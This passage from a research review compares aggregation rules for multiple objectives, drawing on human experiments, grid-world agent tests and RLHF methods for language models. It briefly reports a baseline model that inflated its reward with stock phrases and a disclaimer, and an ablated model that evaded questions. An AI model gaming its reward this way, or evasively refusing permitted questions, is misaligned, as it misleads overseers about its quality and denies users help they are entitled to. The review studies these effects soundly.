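People who care most about the total would choose A, and people who care most about the minimum would choose C. Moving from A to C takes 2 from the richest and gives 1.2 to the poorest, so C is better for anyone who values a unit to the poorest at more than 1.67 units to the richest. Charness and Rabin's range of 2 to 14 would predict C, but slightly more people chose A.

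Nearly a quarter chose B, which no mixture of the minimum and the sum ranks strictly first. Summing square roots does rank it first, so some of these participants may have had a gently concave curve in mind. Others may have picked the middle option as a compromise.

Participants agreed much more when one option had both the highest total and the highest minimum. In a companion experiment, 57 of 68 chose such an option, even though the others would have brought the chooser's own share closer to a third of the total, which one theory of inequality aversion treats as ideal. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that concern for the total and the minimum explained their results better than a dislike of inequality itself.

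Engelmann and Strobel's participants were students of economics and business. Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt repeated some of the choices in 2006 with other groups and found that economics students were unusually keen on the largest total. People in general may therefore give the poorest more weight than Engelmann and Strobel's participants did.

All these choices divide gains. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* examined how 68 participants allocate harm, which is closer to the choice between plan S (a loss of 2 on each objective) and plan T (a loss of 4 on one). Participants could let one person bear a large harm or spread harm over a group, though spreading it increased the total. They spread it in 59 per cent of trials, and on average accepted about 68 extra seconds of harm to keep one person from bearing a disproportionate share.

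This preference for spreading harm is the opposite of what follows from applying the convex half of prospect theory's curve to each person and adding up the results. Only a modest majority held it. Together with Chung and colleagues' finding that people prefer to spread sure losses over two goods, this result suggests that spreading harm doesn't depend on people's attitudes to gambles.

### Caution for oneself and fairness to others

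In 2016, Kameda and colleagues looked for a link between how people gamble and how they share. According to *Economics of the community mechanism*, participants divided payoffs among three other people and also chose lotteries for themselves. Those who gave priority to the lowest share tended to choose lotteries with the highest minimum payoff. Those who preferred the largest total tended to choose riskier, more profitable lotteries.

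Participants also tended to show interest in the lowest payoff in both tasks, even if they didn't follow maximin. When they showed this interest, the right temporoparietal junction, a region at the side of the brain, became more active. Earlier work had linked this region to taking another person's perspective, and Kameda and colleagues conjectured that both kinds of choice involve imagining oneself in a different position.

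This study is the best evidence that caution and concern for the worst-off are related in people. But people can look at the lowest payoff without giving it extra weight, just as a traveller can read a hotel's worst reviews and book it anyway. The brain evidence is also indirect, since the same region is active in many tasks. And the lotteries differed in the size of their smallest gain, so they tested caution about chance, not loss aversion. The study therefore supports a link between conservatism and soft maximin, two of the ideas in Smith and colleagues' heading, but provides little evidence about the third, loss aversion.

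In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about why people help the worst-off. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. Some members' fields had many trees and others' had few. Participants chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could either collect as many trees as possible, which benefited those with the best fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged.

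Some participants knew which field they had, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance. The odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were higher behind the veil in four of the five studies, by factors between 2.2 and 9.3. The largest factor came from the first study, which was fairly small. The factors in the two large studies were 2.6 and 2.2.

The researchers then assigned everyone a new field and asked whether they would keep their principle. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now earn more under the other principle. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now gain by switching, only 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the others kept theirs. Many participants therefore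 had reasons to help the worst-off beyond the risk of getting a bad field themselves.

Participants' attitudes to risk did little to predict their choices. In the first study, they accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51.2 per cent. Participants explained their choices after making them, which weakens the comparison. Someone who has chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally mention fairness, whether or not it was the original motive.

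The difference from Kameda and colleagues may also come from how each team measured caution. Weidinger and colleagues used a short questionnaire after the task, while Kameda and colleagues used lotteries that closely resembled the sharing task, and similar tasks tend to produce similar answers. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch separated caution about one's own risk from concern for others more cleanly, by comparing choices behind a veil that affected other people with choices that affected only the person deciding. Weidinger and colleagues report that her participants gave the worst-off position more priority when other people were involved. Participants faced a risk to themselves in both cases, so concern for others must have added to that priority.

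When Weidinger and colleagues told participants that the other players were bots, people behind the veil still helped the disadvantaged more often than people who knew their field, even though bots can't benefit from a bonus. When participants saw the principles only as "Principle A" and "Principle B", with charts of the outcomes, the veil had no significant effect on their choice. The numbers alone were evidently not enough to bring out the preference, so a designer who asks people to choose between formulas or graphs may get different answers from one who describes what happens to whom.

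The participants also had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a principle that combines a guaranteed minimum with maximization, the kind most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred.

### From money and persons to unlike aims

Almost all of this evidence concerns money. Of the 185 studies in Brown and colleagues' review, 154 used only money as the reward, while eight used consumer goods and two used health. Brown and colleagues also left out studies that only compared buying and selling prices, because converting those prices into a coefficient would have required assumptions that the original researchers hadn't made. The sharing experiments use one unit for everyone, but the reservoir operator has no such common unit.

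The people in these experiments also have claims on one another, which objectives do not. Someone who refuses to leave a stranger with nothing may be willing to give up the piano entirely to become a better violinist. Her piano objective falls to zero, but nobody has reason to complain. Preferences about sharing between people are good evidence of how an agent should serve several people, but not of how it should balance one person's aims.

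The few experiments on how one person weighs different aims have given conflicting results. With two consumer goods, people preferred mixtures even when giving things up, which favours a concave curve. With commuting time and company, most people protected whatever they already had plenty of. A more direct test would ask participants how well several parts of their lives are going, then have them choose between a small improvement in the worst part and a larger one in another. Varying the size of the larger improvement would show how much priority participants give the worst part. Repeating the test with choices that make one part worse than it is now would separate that priority from loss aversion.

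## Simulated agents: experiments in small artificial worlds

Human experiments can show how much priority people give to an aim that is doing badly, but they can't show what happens when a machine applies a rule thousands of times. To study that, researchers have used reinforcement learning agents in grid worlds, which are small maps where an agent moves from tile to tile and collects rewards and penalties.

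The agents in these experiments keep a separate estimate for each objective. For every action in every situation, an agent might store one number for the food it expects to collect from then on and another for the drink. After each step, it moves both numbers towards what it received plus what it now expects. To choose an action, the agent applies the aggregation rule to each action's stored numbers and takes the action with the highest result, apart from some random choices that help it explore. In a comment on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, one of the researchers behind SFELLA confirms that the objectives are combined at this point and not during learning. A good rule can therefore still produce bad behaviour if the estimates are wrong.

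### Food, drink and curiosity

Matthias Rolf tested MORE in 2020 in a world with two resources, which Smith and colleagues later rebuilt. It has three tiles in a row, and each step on a tile changes the agent's food and drink:

| Tile | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +0.1 | −0.09 |
| Middle | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Drink | −0.018 | +0.02 |

A later passage in their article gives different figures, but the ones above reproduce the totals it reports.

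An agent that maximises the sum of its food and drink does best by standing on the food tile forever. Its total rises by 10 points every 1,000 steps, while its drink falls by 90. To keep both resources growing, an agent has to spend about 15 to 18 per cent of its collecting time on food and the rest on drink.

Smith and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for 20,000 steps. The weighted-sum agent settled on one resource, while the MORE and SFELLA agents alternated. The researchers gave the agents a running record of their recent income because the right move from the middle tile depends on which resource is short.

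Over the last 5,000 steps, MORE gained an average of 7.1 drink and 0.55 food, and SFELLA gained 6.9 drink and 0.98 food. SFELLA is the softer rule, yet it did slightly better than MORE on food, the lowest objective for both. The difference is about what an agent gains from four steps on the food tile.

Both were far from the best possible result. A fixed routine of 10 steps on food, 50 on drink and one step across the middle each way would have gained about 7.9 of each. This may be partly because the agents discounted the future so heavily that a reward 20 steps away counted for only 12 per cent of its value. The experiment shows that a concave rule can stop an agent from abandoning one need, but not that the agent will serve both needs well.

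In that world, food and drink had equal priority. In *Priority-objective reinforcement learning*, Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021) studied needs of unequal urgency, using a version of MORE with an added threshold constant. They compared it with a weighted sum, a fixed ranking of objectives and a method based on ready-made routines. The older methods' results depended strongly on the designer's exact reward values, while the modified MORE performed adequately in every case they tested.

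Their 2022 study of C-MORE applied the same idea to curiosity. Designers often give learning agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, to help them find rewards they would otherwise miss. But a drone looking for new charging stations can run out of battery on the way. Al-Husaini and Rolf gave their agents two survival needs, energy and physical health, and a curiosity bonus for visiting rarely visited tiles. Every move used energy. The agents started in a corner with modest supplies, and the richer tiles were further away, among tiles that caused damage.

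The study used two maps, one of 7 by 7 tiles and one of 7 by 20. On each map, the researchers ran one version that added energy and health together and one that kept them separate. C-MORE gave each survival objective a 5-point head start over curiosity. The table shows the share of time an objective's total was clearly negative, over ten runs of 100,000 steps.

| Map | Objective | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
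|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Energy and health combined | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Small | Energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Small | Health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Large | Energy and health combined | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large | Energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| Large | Health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

C-MORE explored effectively despite its caution, finding the rich tiles faster and more consistently than the weighted sum on the small map and about equally well on the large one.

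The size of the gap is partly due to the objectives' different scales, however. The curiosity bonus could reach almost 8 points per step, while the richest distant tile gave 3 points on each survival need, so an agent that adds these numbers will naturally spend its time exploring. Al-Husaini and Rolf chose constants that favoured survival under C-MORE, but they don't describe adjusting the weights of the weighted sum to do the same. Their results are good evidence against the common practice of simply adding a curiosity bonus to the other objectives, but weaker evidence that no set of weights would have worked.

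### Four worlds where haste causes damage

The main tests of SFELLA used four worlds from *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. In each one, the agent gets a main reward for finishing a task quickly and a safety reward based on changes in the state of its surroundings. For example, an agent that opens a door loses a point and gets it back by closing the door. The researchers grade the agent on a third score that it never sees, which is the main reward minus a penalty for any damage left at the end.

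- Breakable Bottles: the agent carries two bottles along a corridor of five tiles. It earns 25 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per step. It can carry both bottles at once, but then has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each tile along the way. A dropped bottle breaks and costs 50 points in the hidden score.
- Unbreakable Bottles: the rules are the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
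- Doors: the agent can walk around a corridor in 10 moves or go straight through some doors. Going through takes 6 moves if it leaves the doors open and 8 if it closes them. Each open door costs 10 points in the hidden score.
- Sokoban: a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can quickly push it into a corner, where it will stay for good, or take longer and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. Each wall touching the box at the end costs 25 points in the hidden score.

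In Breakable Bottles, delivering the bottles one at a time takes 14 steps and earns a hidden score of 36. Carrying both at once takes 6 steps if neither breaks, but there is a 27 per cent chance that one breaks and the agent has to fetch another. Carrying both raises the average main reward from 36 to about 41.6 but lowers the average hidden score to about 28.

A plain sum of the two rewards favours carrying both, because the agent gains 5.6 points of main reward and loses only 0.27 points of safety. SFELLA favours carrying one at a time, as its designers intended, because its logarithm shrinks the gain to 0.14 and its exponential raises the loss to 0.31.

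TLO-A, the rule that puts safety first up to a threshold, also favours carrying one bottle at a time. But the agent gets stuck if it picks up the second bottle while exploring. It can only move left, move right or pick up a bottle, so it can't put one down. Every step towards the destination risks a breakage, which would take safety below the threshold. The agent loses a point of main reward for each step it stands still, but under TLO-A main reward counts only after safety, so it stays where it is.

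SFELLA would keep walking in the same situation, because the loss from waiting continues to grow and the rule magnifies that loss too. Smith and colleagues accept that stopping is probably the right policy if the first objective is about safety and the second is optional. Stopping is a poor policy if a long delay is also dangerous.

### SFELLA against the thresholded rule

In their first experiment, Smith and colleagues let each agent learn for 5,000 episodes, or attempts at the task. They then ran another 100 episodes with learning switched off, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The next table gives the average hidden scores during learning.

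| World | SFELLA | TLO-A | Weighted sum | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 4.08 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | −9.33 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 16.35 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 5.28 |

These are the scores after learning:

| World | SFELLA | TLO-A | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
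| Doors | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 |
| Sokoban | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

SFELLA did better than TLO-A during learning in three of the four worlds. This matters for an agent that has to learn while in use, because its mistakes during learning cause real damage. SFELLA's lead was substantial only in Breakable Bottles, where TLO-A tended to stall. In some repetitions, TLO-A's main reward stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA's only at around episode 4,000. By then the agent was exploring less and no longer picked up the second bottle.

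TLO-A's lead in Sokoban (21 points during learning and 36 afterwards) is larger than SFELLA's three leads combined, which add up to about 6 points.

The scores suggest that SFELLA failed in Sokoban because of poor learning rather than a poor ranking of the outcomes. The safe route scores 40 and the corner scores −4, so an average of 4.36 is exactly what would result if 19 runs out of 100 learned the safe route and the other 81 learned the corner. With accurate estimates, SFELLA would pick the safe route, provided the agent then puts the box back. After the transform, the displaced box would subtract 1.72 from the total, and the six extra steps only about 0.14. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to put the box back will expect a loss of safety on both routes, so the shorter one will look better. Smith and colleagues suggest that in this world it may be especially important to get safety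 right before pursuing the main task, which is what TLO-A does.

The weighted-sum agent did best in Unbreakable Bottles, where dropping a bottle wastes only the time it takes to pick it up, so caution has little value. In Doors, the agent left the doors open because that saves two steps and loses a single point of safety.

ELA suffered from the problem of scale. It gives main rewards of 36 and 44 the same value to 15 decimal places, so the agent has practically no reason to hurry. SEBA did no better than the weighted sum because it squares the safety reward. The square of a positive number is also positive, so SEBA penalises an agent that expects to repair some damage as if it expected to cause more. Smith and colleagues recognized that these worlds don't suit SEBA.

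Smith and colleagues selected SFELLA for further study because it had done best of their new functions in these same worlds. The best of several candidates usually leads partly because it happens to suit the particular test, so SFELLA's advantage would probably shrink in new worlds. The 100 repetitions show that the differences aren't due to luck in learning, but they don't solve this problem, because there are still only four worlds and two of them share a map.

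### Changing the scale of the rewards

Smith and colleagues expected SFELLA to have its greatest advantage when the rewards changed scale, because TLO-A's threshold suits only one scale of safety reward. They repeated the experiment with the safety reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100, and then did the same with the main reward.

With the safety reward rescaled, SFELLA did significantly better than TLO-A in 6 of the 16 cases and worse in 2, with no significant difference in the other 8. (The article's text gives 5 wins, but the results table shows 6.) With the main reward rescaled, SFELLA did better in 10 cases and worse in 5. Smith and colleagues concluded that the results went against their hypothesis.

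Counting wins hides how large the differences are. Averaging the hidden scores during learning over the four worlds gives a fuller picture:

| Change | SFELLA | TLO-A | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 10.9 | 3.7 |
| Safety × 0.01 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Safety × 0.1 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Safety × 10 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Safety × 100 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| Main × 0.01 | 11.7 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
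| Main × 0.1 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Main × 10 | 6.9 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Main × 100 | 6.9 | 10.9 | 3.6 |

TLO-A's average hardly changes when the main reward is rescaled, because the rule involves no comparison between the main reward and safety. The average drops when the safety reward is scaled down, because even the penalty for a broken bottle then stays within the threshold. SFELLA's average ranges from 3.6 to 11.7 depending on the choice of scale.

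The weighted sum has the highest average in the table. With the safety reward multiplied by 100, it scored best during learning in all four worlds. After learning, it scored 36 in Breakable Bottles, 43 in Doors, 40 in Sokoban and 43.62 in Unbreakable Bottles, matching or nearly matching the best result by any agent in each world. A designer who gave safety a weight of 100 would have done better than with either of the more complicated rules.

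This is less surprising given how the hidden score works. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes it as an arbitrary weighted combination of the two objectives, in which a unit of safety is worth between 10 and 50 units of main reward. The tests therefore grade every agent with a weighted sum. They can show how close a rule comes to that sum when the designer doesn't know the weights, but not whether helping the lowest objective is a better way to judge outcomes.

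SFELLA does have an advantage when the right weights are unknown. It beat the weighted sum in six of the nine rows, often by a wide margin. Where it lost, the weights were either well chosen or put so little emphasis on safety that every rule did badly. This supports the more modest claim that a concave rule tolerates badly chosen weights better than a plain sum does. TLO-A tolerated them even better when the error was in the main reward.

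### Smooth curves and coarse steps

Smith and colleagues attributed SFELLA's faster learning in Breakable Bottles to its continuous curve, which responds to every change in either objective, unlike TLO-A's threshold.

To test this explanation, they rounded the estimates for one of the objectives to the nearest multiple of a fixed step before applying SFELLA's transform, which turned its curve into a step function. The table gives some of the scores during learning in Breakable Bottles, where TLO-A scored 1.82.

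| Size of step | Safety rounded | Main reward rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.61 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 4.08 | 6.37 |
| 100 | 1.39 | −40.38 |

Performance fell as the steps became coarser, as the researchers had predicted. But the most damaging steps were so coarse that they removed information the agent needed. When the step is 100, a broken bottle rounds to zero, and the agent scores about the same as one using a weighted sum. Main rewards of 36 and 44 also round to zero, so the agent has no reason to finish the task. With steps of 1, the curve already has many jumps, yet SFELLA still scored more than twice as high as TLO-A. In Unbreakable Bottles, rounding the safety reward helped slightly. The test shows that an agent needs to tell good outcomes from bad ones, which would be true under any rule.

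The weighted sum is a better test of smoothness because it is smooth and gives no priority to the lowest objective. In Breakable Bottles, it scored 1.48 with the original rewards and 6.05 with safety multiplied by 100, close to SFELLA's 6.54. Smoothness alone was therefore not enough, because the agent also had to give safety enough weight. With that weight, it learned almost as fast as SFELLA without any concavity or loss aversion. The faster learning is evidence for letting objectives trade off continuously at a sensible rate, but only weak evidence for the principle itself.

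The earlier version of the study includes a test that the journal article leaves out, in which Smith and colleagues applied SFELLA to each reward as it arrived instead of to the estimated totals. SFELLA then lost its lead in Breakable Bottles and did much worse than TLO-A in Doors. The results puzzled them because they had expected the change to make the agent more cautious. They suggested that the change might have stopped the agent from exploring.

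A simpler explanation is that SFELLA gives the agent a strong reason to hurry. Applied to single rewards, it changes the reward for each step from −1 to −1.72 and shrinks the reward for a delivery from 25 points to about 3.3. Carrying both bottles at once saves eight steps, which is now worth almost 14 points, far more than the deliveries themselves. Breaking a bottle loses only 1.72 points plus the time to fetch another, so the agent hurries and breaks things. In Doors, it has the same reason to leave the doors open.

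The two methods can disagree when the agent adds up a sequence of different rewards, as with the two weekly schedules in the discussion of caution. Here the disagreement makes a cautious formula produce reckless behaviour. Smith and colleagues had assumed that the methods would agree in the long run.

### Gold

The third experiment added a gold tile to the food-and-drink world to test how the rules respond to something valuable that never runs short. Each step on the tile adds gold and drains 0.018 food and 0.09 drink. Unlike food and drink, gold doesn't decrease when the agent is elsewhere. Smith and colleagues predicted that SFELLA would collect much more gold than MORE, whose curve levels off.

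At first this didn't happen. With gold worth 0.1 per step, both agents spent only about 4 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile. SFELLA did gain more food than MORE, which spent more time on the empty tile. Smith and colleagues compare this to what is lost by switching between tasks. A rule that requires balance at every moment makes the agent switch more often, which can leave less to divide between the objectives.

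The difference appeared when they raised the value of gold. At 1.6 per step, SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile and collected roughly 413 units, while MORE spent 40 steps there and collected 64.

MORE's visits peaked when gold was worth between 0.2 and 0.4 per step and declined at higher values. Its curve is nearly flat by a score of 3, which takes 15 visits to reach at 0.2 per step but only 2 at 1.6. The agent behaves like a worker with a fixed income target, who works fewer hours after a pay rise. SFELLA's visits hardly increased between 0.8 and 1.6, and Smith and colleagues suspect that they would also fall if gold were worth more.

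When gold was worth 1.6, SFELLA gained nearly 100 units of gold per 1,000 steps while averaging "only -2 in drink and food reward". Smith and colleagues regard this as a success for SFELLA, but the negative average means that the agent was running down the food and drink it needed to live. When gold was worth 0.1, both supplies were growing slowly.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what drink represents. If it is a product the agent sells, losing a little for so much gold is an excellent trade. If it is water, the agent will eventually die of thirst, and MORE's insensitivity to gold is much more sensible. The experiment confirms that SFELLA is more sensitive to gains, which is one of its designers' companion principles, but here that sensitivity works against the main principle of improving whatever is doing worst.

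### Later work and larger problems

None of these worlds has more than three objectives, whereas Smith and colleagues want a rule that can handle a large number. The maps are also tiny. The bottle worlds have 360 possible situations, according to the *Breakable-Bottles* page of MO-Gymnasium, a software library of test worlds. That is few enough for an agent to store a separate estimate for every action in each situation. An agent in a realistic setting has to generalize from situations it has seen to ones it hasn't, which makes its estimates less accurate. The Sokoban results suggest that SFELLA can fail badly when estimates are poor, even on a map with a handful of tiles.

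Small worlds are still useful for finding faults. If a rule makes an agent stall with two bottles in its hands, or let its drink run down to get gold, it could cause something similar on a larger scale. In a small world, researchers can work out exactly why. Good results transfer less easily, because a larger world can contain problems that the small one doesn't.

SFELLA's results don't seem to have been independently replicated, although Robert Klassert, one of its designers, contributed the bottle worlds to MO-Gymnasium, where anyone can run them.

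Other researchers have continued to work on strict maximin. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that searches for suitable weights on the objectives while learning to act under the resulting weighted sum. This search resembles the adversary in the argument from caution, who picks the least favourable weights. The paper also uses the word "soft", but to mean choosing actions partly at random, with better ones more likely, rather than giving the other objectives some weight.

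The library's version of Breakable Bottles divides the objectives differently from the original SFELLA experiments, which matters to anyone repeating them there. Smith and colleagues combined the time penalty and the delivery reward into a single main objective, but the library reports them separately, which makes three objectives with safety. This doesn't affect a weighted sum with the same weight on both, but it does affect SFELLA, because time becomes an objective that can only go down. Using the same step counts as before, SFELLA values the 14 steps of the safe method at about −1.2 million and the average of 8.4 steps for the risky method at about −4,600. The possible breakage still subtracts only 0.31, so SFELLA now favours carrying both bottles at once, even though the task is unchanged and SFELLA protected the bottles when time and delivery were combined.

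## Language models: training and testing with several objectives

The agents in the grid worlds had only a few hundred situations to learn about. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, and its developers usually want each one to meet several objectives, such as helping the user and doing no harm.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers first take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then ask people which of two responses is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. Each objective can have its own reward model. In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward models score them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits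 how far the language model moves from where it started this stage.

The algorithm needs one number for each response, so developers combine the scores, most by taking a weighted average. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, point out that an average can hide one very low score. Suppose response A is a clear guide to something dangerous and scores 6 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, while response B scores 1 on both. With equal weights, both average 1, so training does not favor B.

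### The Inada reward transformation

The alternative that Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose borrows from the Inada conditions, an extreme form of diminishing returns in economics. Bread is enormously valuable to someone who has none, and more of it adds practically nothing for someone who has plenty. For a reward r, the transformed value is

- β × (r − τ) when r is at or below τ;
- ((r − τ + 1)^(1 − γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) when r is above τ, or ln(r − τ + 1) if γ is 1.

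The threshold τ (tau) is the lowest satisfactory score. The penalty factor β (beta) sets how steeply the value falls as the score drops below the threshold, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly gains above it lose value. When β is 1 and γ is 0, the curve is a straight line.

The researchers settled on a threshold of 0, a penalty factor of 2 and a γ of 1. With these values, positive scores become ln(r + 1), as under SFELLA, and negative scores double.

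| Score | Inada transformation, chosen values | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −12 | −402 |
| −3 | −6 | −19.1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1.72 |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The curve's slope is 2 just below zero and 1 just above it, so it has a true kink, which SFELLA lacks. Its loss-aversion index is 2 by Wakker and Köbberling's definition. This is close to the average of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found in people, but only by coincidence, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best win rates on a validation set.

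The curve is straight below zero, so if a developer applied it to both objectives, it would give no reason to spread a loss across them rather than concentrate it on one. The curve also does not meet the Inada conditions there, because they require the slope to grow without limit as the good runs out.

In the main experiment, the researchers transformed only harmlessness and added helpfulness unchanged. Response A then gets 6 − 8 = −2 and response B gets about 1.7, so B wins. An evasive response that scored −4 on helpfulness and 6 on harmlessness would get about −2.1, because most of its surplus harmlessness no longer counts. But this version doesn't always give more weight to the objective with the lower score. When a response scores −10 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, a point of harmlessness counts twice as much as a point of helpfulness.

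### The Gemma experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Their data came from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had picked the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. They trained a baseline version on the plain sum of the two rewards and other versions with the transformation. They then used a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, to compare each version's replies with the baseline's on about 2,000 test conversations for each objective.

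Excluding ties, the judge preferred the transformed version with the chosen settings in 75 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness. But ties were common and made up 55 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons, so it won only about 34 per cent of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11 per cent.

The judge is a more independent standard than the reward models because neither version was trained on its verdicts, but it belongs to the same family of models, and no people rated the replies. The baseline was also weak. When asked about food and culture, it wrote some pleasantries, added a smiley and then repeated that it was not a doctor. It had evidently learned in training to raise its score with stock phrases.

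The researchers also removed parts of the transformation one at a time. Without the penalty, the win rate on helpfulness fell to 7 per cent, because the model evaded questions. The win rate on harmlessness rose to 88 per cent, but 82 per cent of those comparisons were now ties. Keeping the penalty and replacing the logarithm with a straight line gave win rates of 65 per cent on harmlessness and 60 per cent on helpfulness.

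The formula doesn't explain the evasiveness. Removing the penalty halves the weight on harmlessness below the threshold, so harmlessness never has more weight than in the plain sum. This should have made the model more willing to answer than the baseline, but it was less willing.

Results in the paper's appendix suggest that training varied a great deal for other reasons. With β at 1 and γ at 0, the transformation only subtracts the threshold from the score, which changes every response's total by the same amount. This can't affect which of two responses is better, so in principle training should lead to the same model. It didn't:

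| Reward used in training | Win rate on harmlessness | Win rate on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen transformation | 75% | 52% |
| Plain sum plus 1 | 47% | 67% |
| Plain sum plus 3 | 75% | 52% |
| Plain sum plus 5 | 47% | 57% |

Adding 3 to every total produced the same two win rates as the chosen transformation. The experiment therefore shows that the transformed version behaved differently from the baseline, but not that the kink or the logarithm caused the difference. Finding the cause would require training several models with each rule and comparing their average results. Choosing the settings on a validation set doesn't solve this problem, because a model that turned out well by chance will do well on both the validation and test questions.

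### The lowest group and the lowest average

Developers can also leave out the curve and train on the minimum itself. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did this in *MaxMin-RLHF* for groups of people who want different things from a model. A single reward model trained on everyone's judgements in effect averages them, weighting each group by its share of the feedback. In one of their tests, on film reviews, the majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority cared about brevity. The model trained on the combined judgements wrote very positive text and ignored brevity completely.

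They also proved that such a model must fall short of the best model for a given group by at least an amount proportional to ε × (1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. If two equally distinctive groups supply a tenth and nine tenths of the feedback, this lower limit is nine times as large for the smaller group.

Chakraborty and colleagues sort the judgements into groups by alternately estimating which group each judgement belongs to and refitting each group's reward model. They then train the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest. They report that this method outperformed existing ones on GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B.

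The theorem is a good argument against merging the groups' preferences into one reward. It is a weaker argument for maximizing the minimum, because MaxMin-RLHF also trains one model for everybody, which will usually serve each group less well than a model of its own would. Maximizing the minimum rests on an egalitarian principle, so Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *MPO* that training this way, with several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning, takes a lot of computation and can become unstable when objectives compete. Reward models also make mistakes, and a model trained on faulty scores can learn unintended behaviour. Taking the minimum score makes this worse when one reward model scores everything too low, because that model's errors then determine the result.

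The scores also need a common scale. If one objective's scores are always below the others', max-min training depends almost entirely on that objective, even when its scores are high for that objective. Wang and colleagues therefore shift each reward by an amount that depends on how the starting model's responses score. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, which score 10 and 12 on helpfulness and −1 and 1 on harmlessness. With the drift penalty set to 1, the shift removes the 11-point difference between the scales, and both pairs become −1.4 and 0.6.

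The shift doesn't remove the problem of units. If the harmlessness scores were −10 and 10 instead, they would become −19.3 and 0.7, and a bad harmlessness score would again overwhelm everything else.

To reduce training, Wang and colleagues start from models that each specialize in one objective and multiply their probabilities, each raised to a power that sets its weight. Suppose one model gives three possible answers probabilities of 70, 5 and 25 per cent, and another gives them 5, 70 and 25 per cent. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are 30, 30 and 40 per cent, so the third answer becomes the most likely even though neither model gave it the highest probability. Wang and colleagues report that, on a model with 7 billion parameters, their method matches or exceeds the results of MaxMin-RLHF with much less computation.

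Their derivation also shows that the model that maximizes the lowest average reward is the best model for a particular weighted sum, whose weights are the least favourable ones an adversary could pick. No weights made Korhonen's balanced product C the best choice, because a buyer must choose a single product, while a language model can spread its probability over many responses and only the averages count. In this setting, the advantage of max-min training is that it finds the right weights, so the developer doesn't have to know them beforehand.

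### Choosing training examples by their weakest score

A model can satisfy a rule about averages by serving one objective in half of its responses and another in the rest. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead seek balance within each response. They had a model write eight candidate replies at each turn of a conversation, and a judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 on two objectives. The reply with the highest minimum score became the preferred example, and the one with the lowest minimum score became the rejected example. They broke ties in favor of the higher sum of scores, which makes the ranking leximin when there are two objectives.

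They discarded pairs whose minimums differed by less than 0.25, since the model could learn little from them. They then trained the model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard method that makes preferred examples more likely relative to rejected ones.

One of the two tasks was emotional support, where the objectives were practical help and emotional comfort. The other was haggling over second-hand goods, where the objectives were a good price for the seller and a warm tone. For each task, Tu and colleagues used 300 conversations and set aside a tenth for testing.

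| Task | Lower score, before and after | Gap between the scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.37 to 0.64 | 0.26 to 0.16 |
| Haggling | 0.58 to 0.66 | 0.18 to 0.14 |

In emotional support, both objectives improved, with practical help rising from 0.53 to 0.72 and comfort from 0.47 to 0.71. The average therefore rose too, which is unusual for a rule based only on the minimum.

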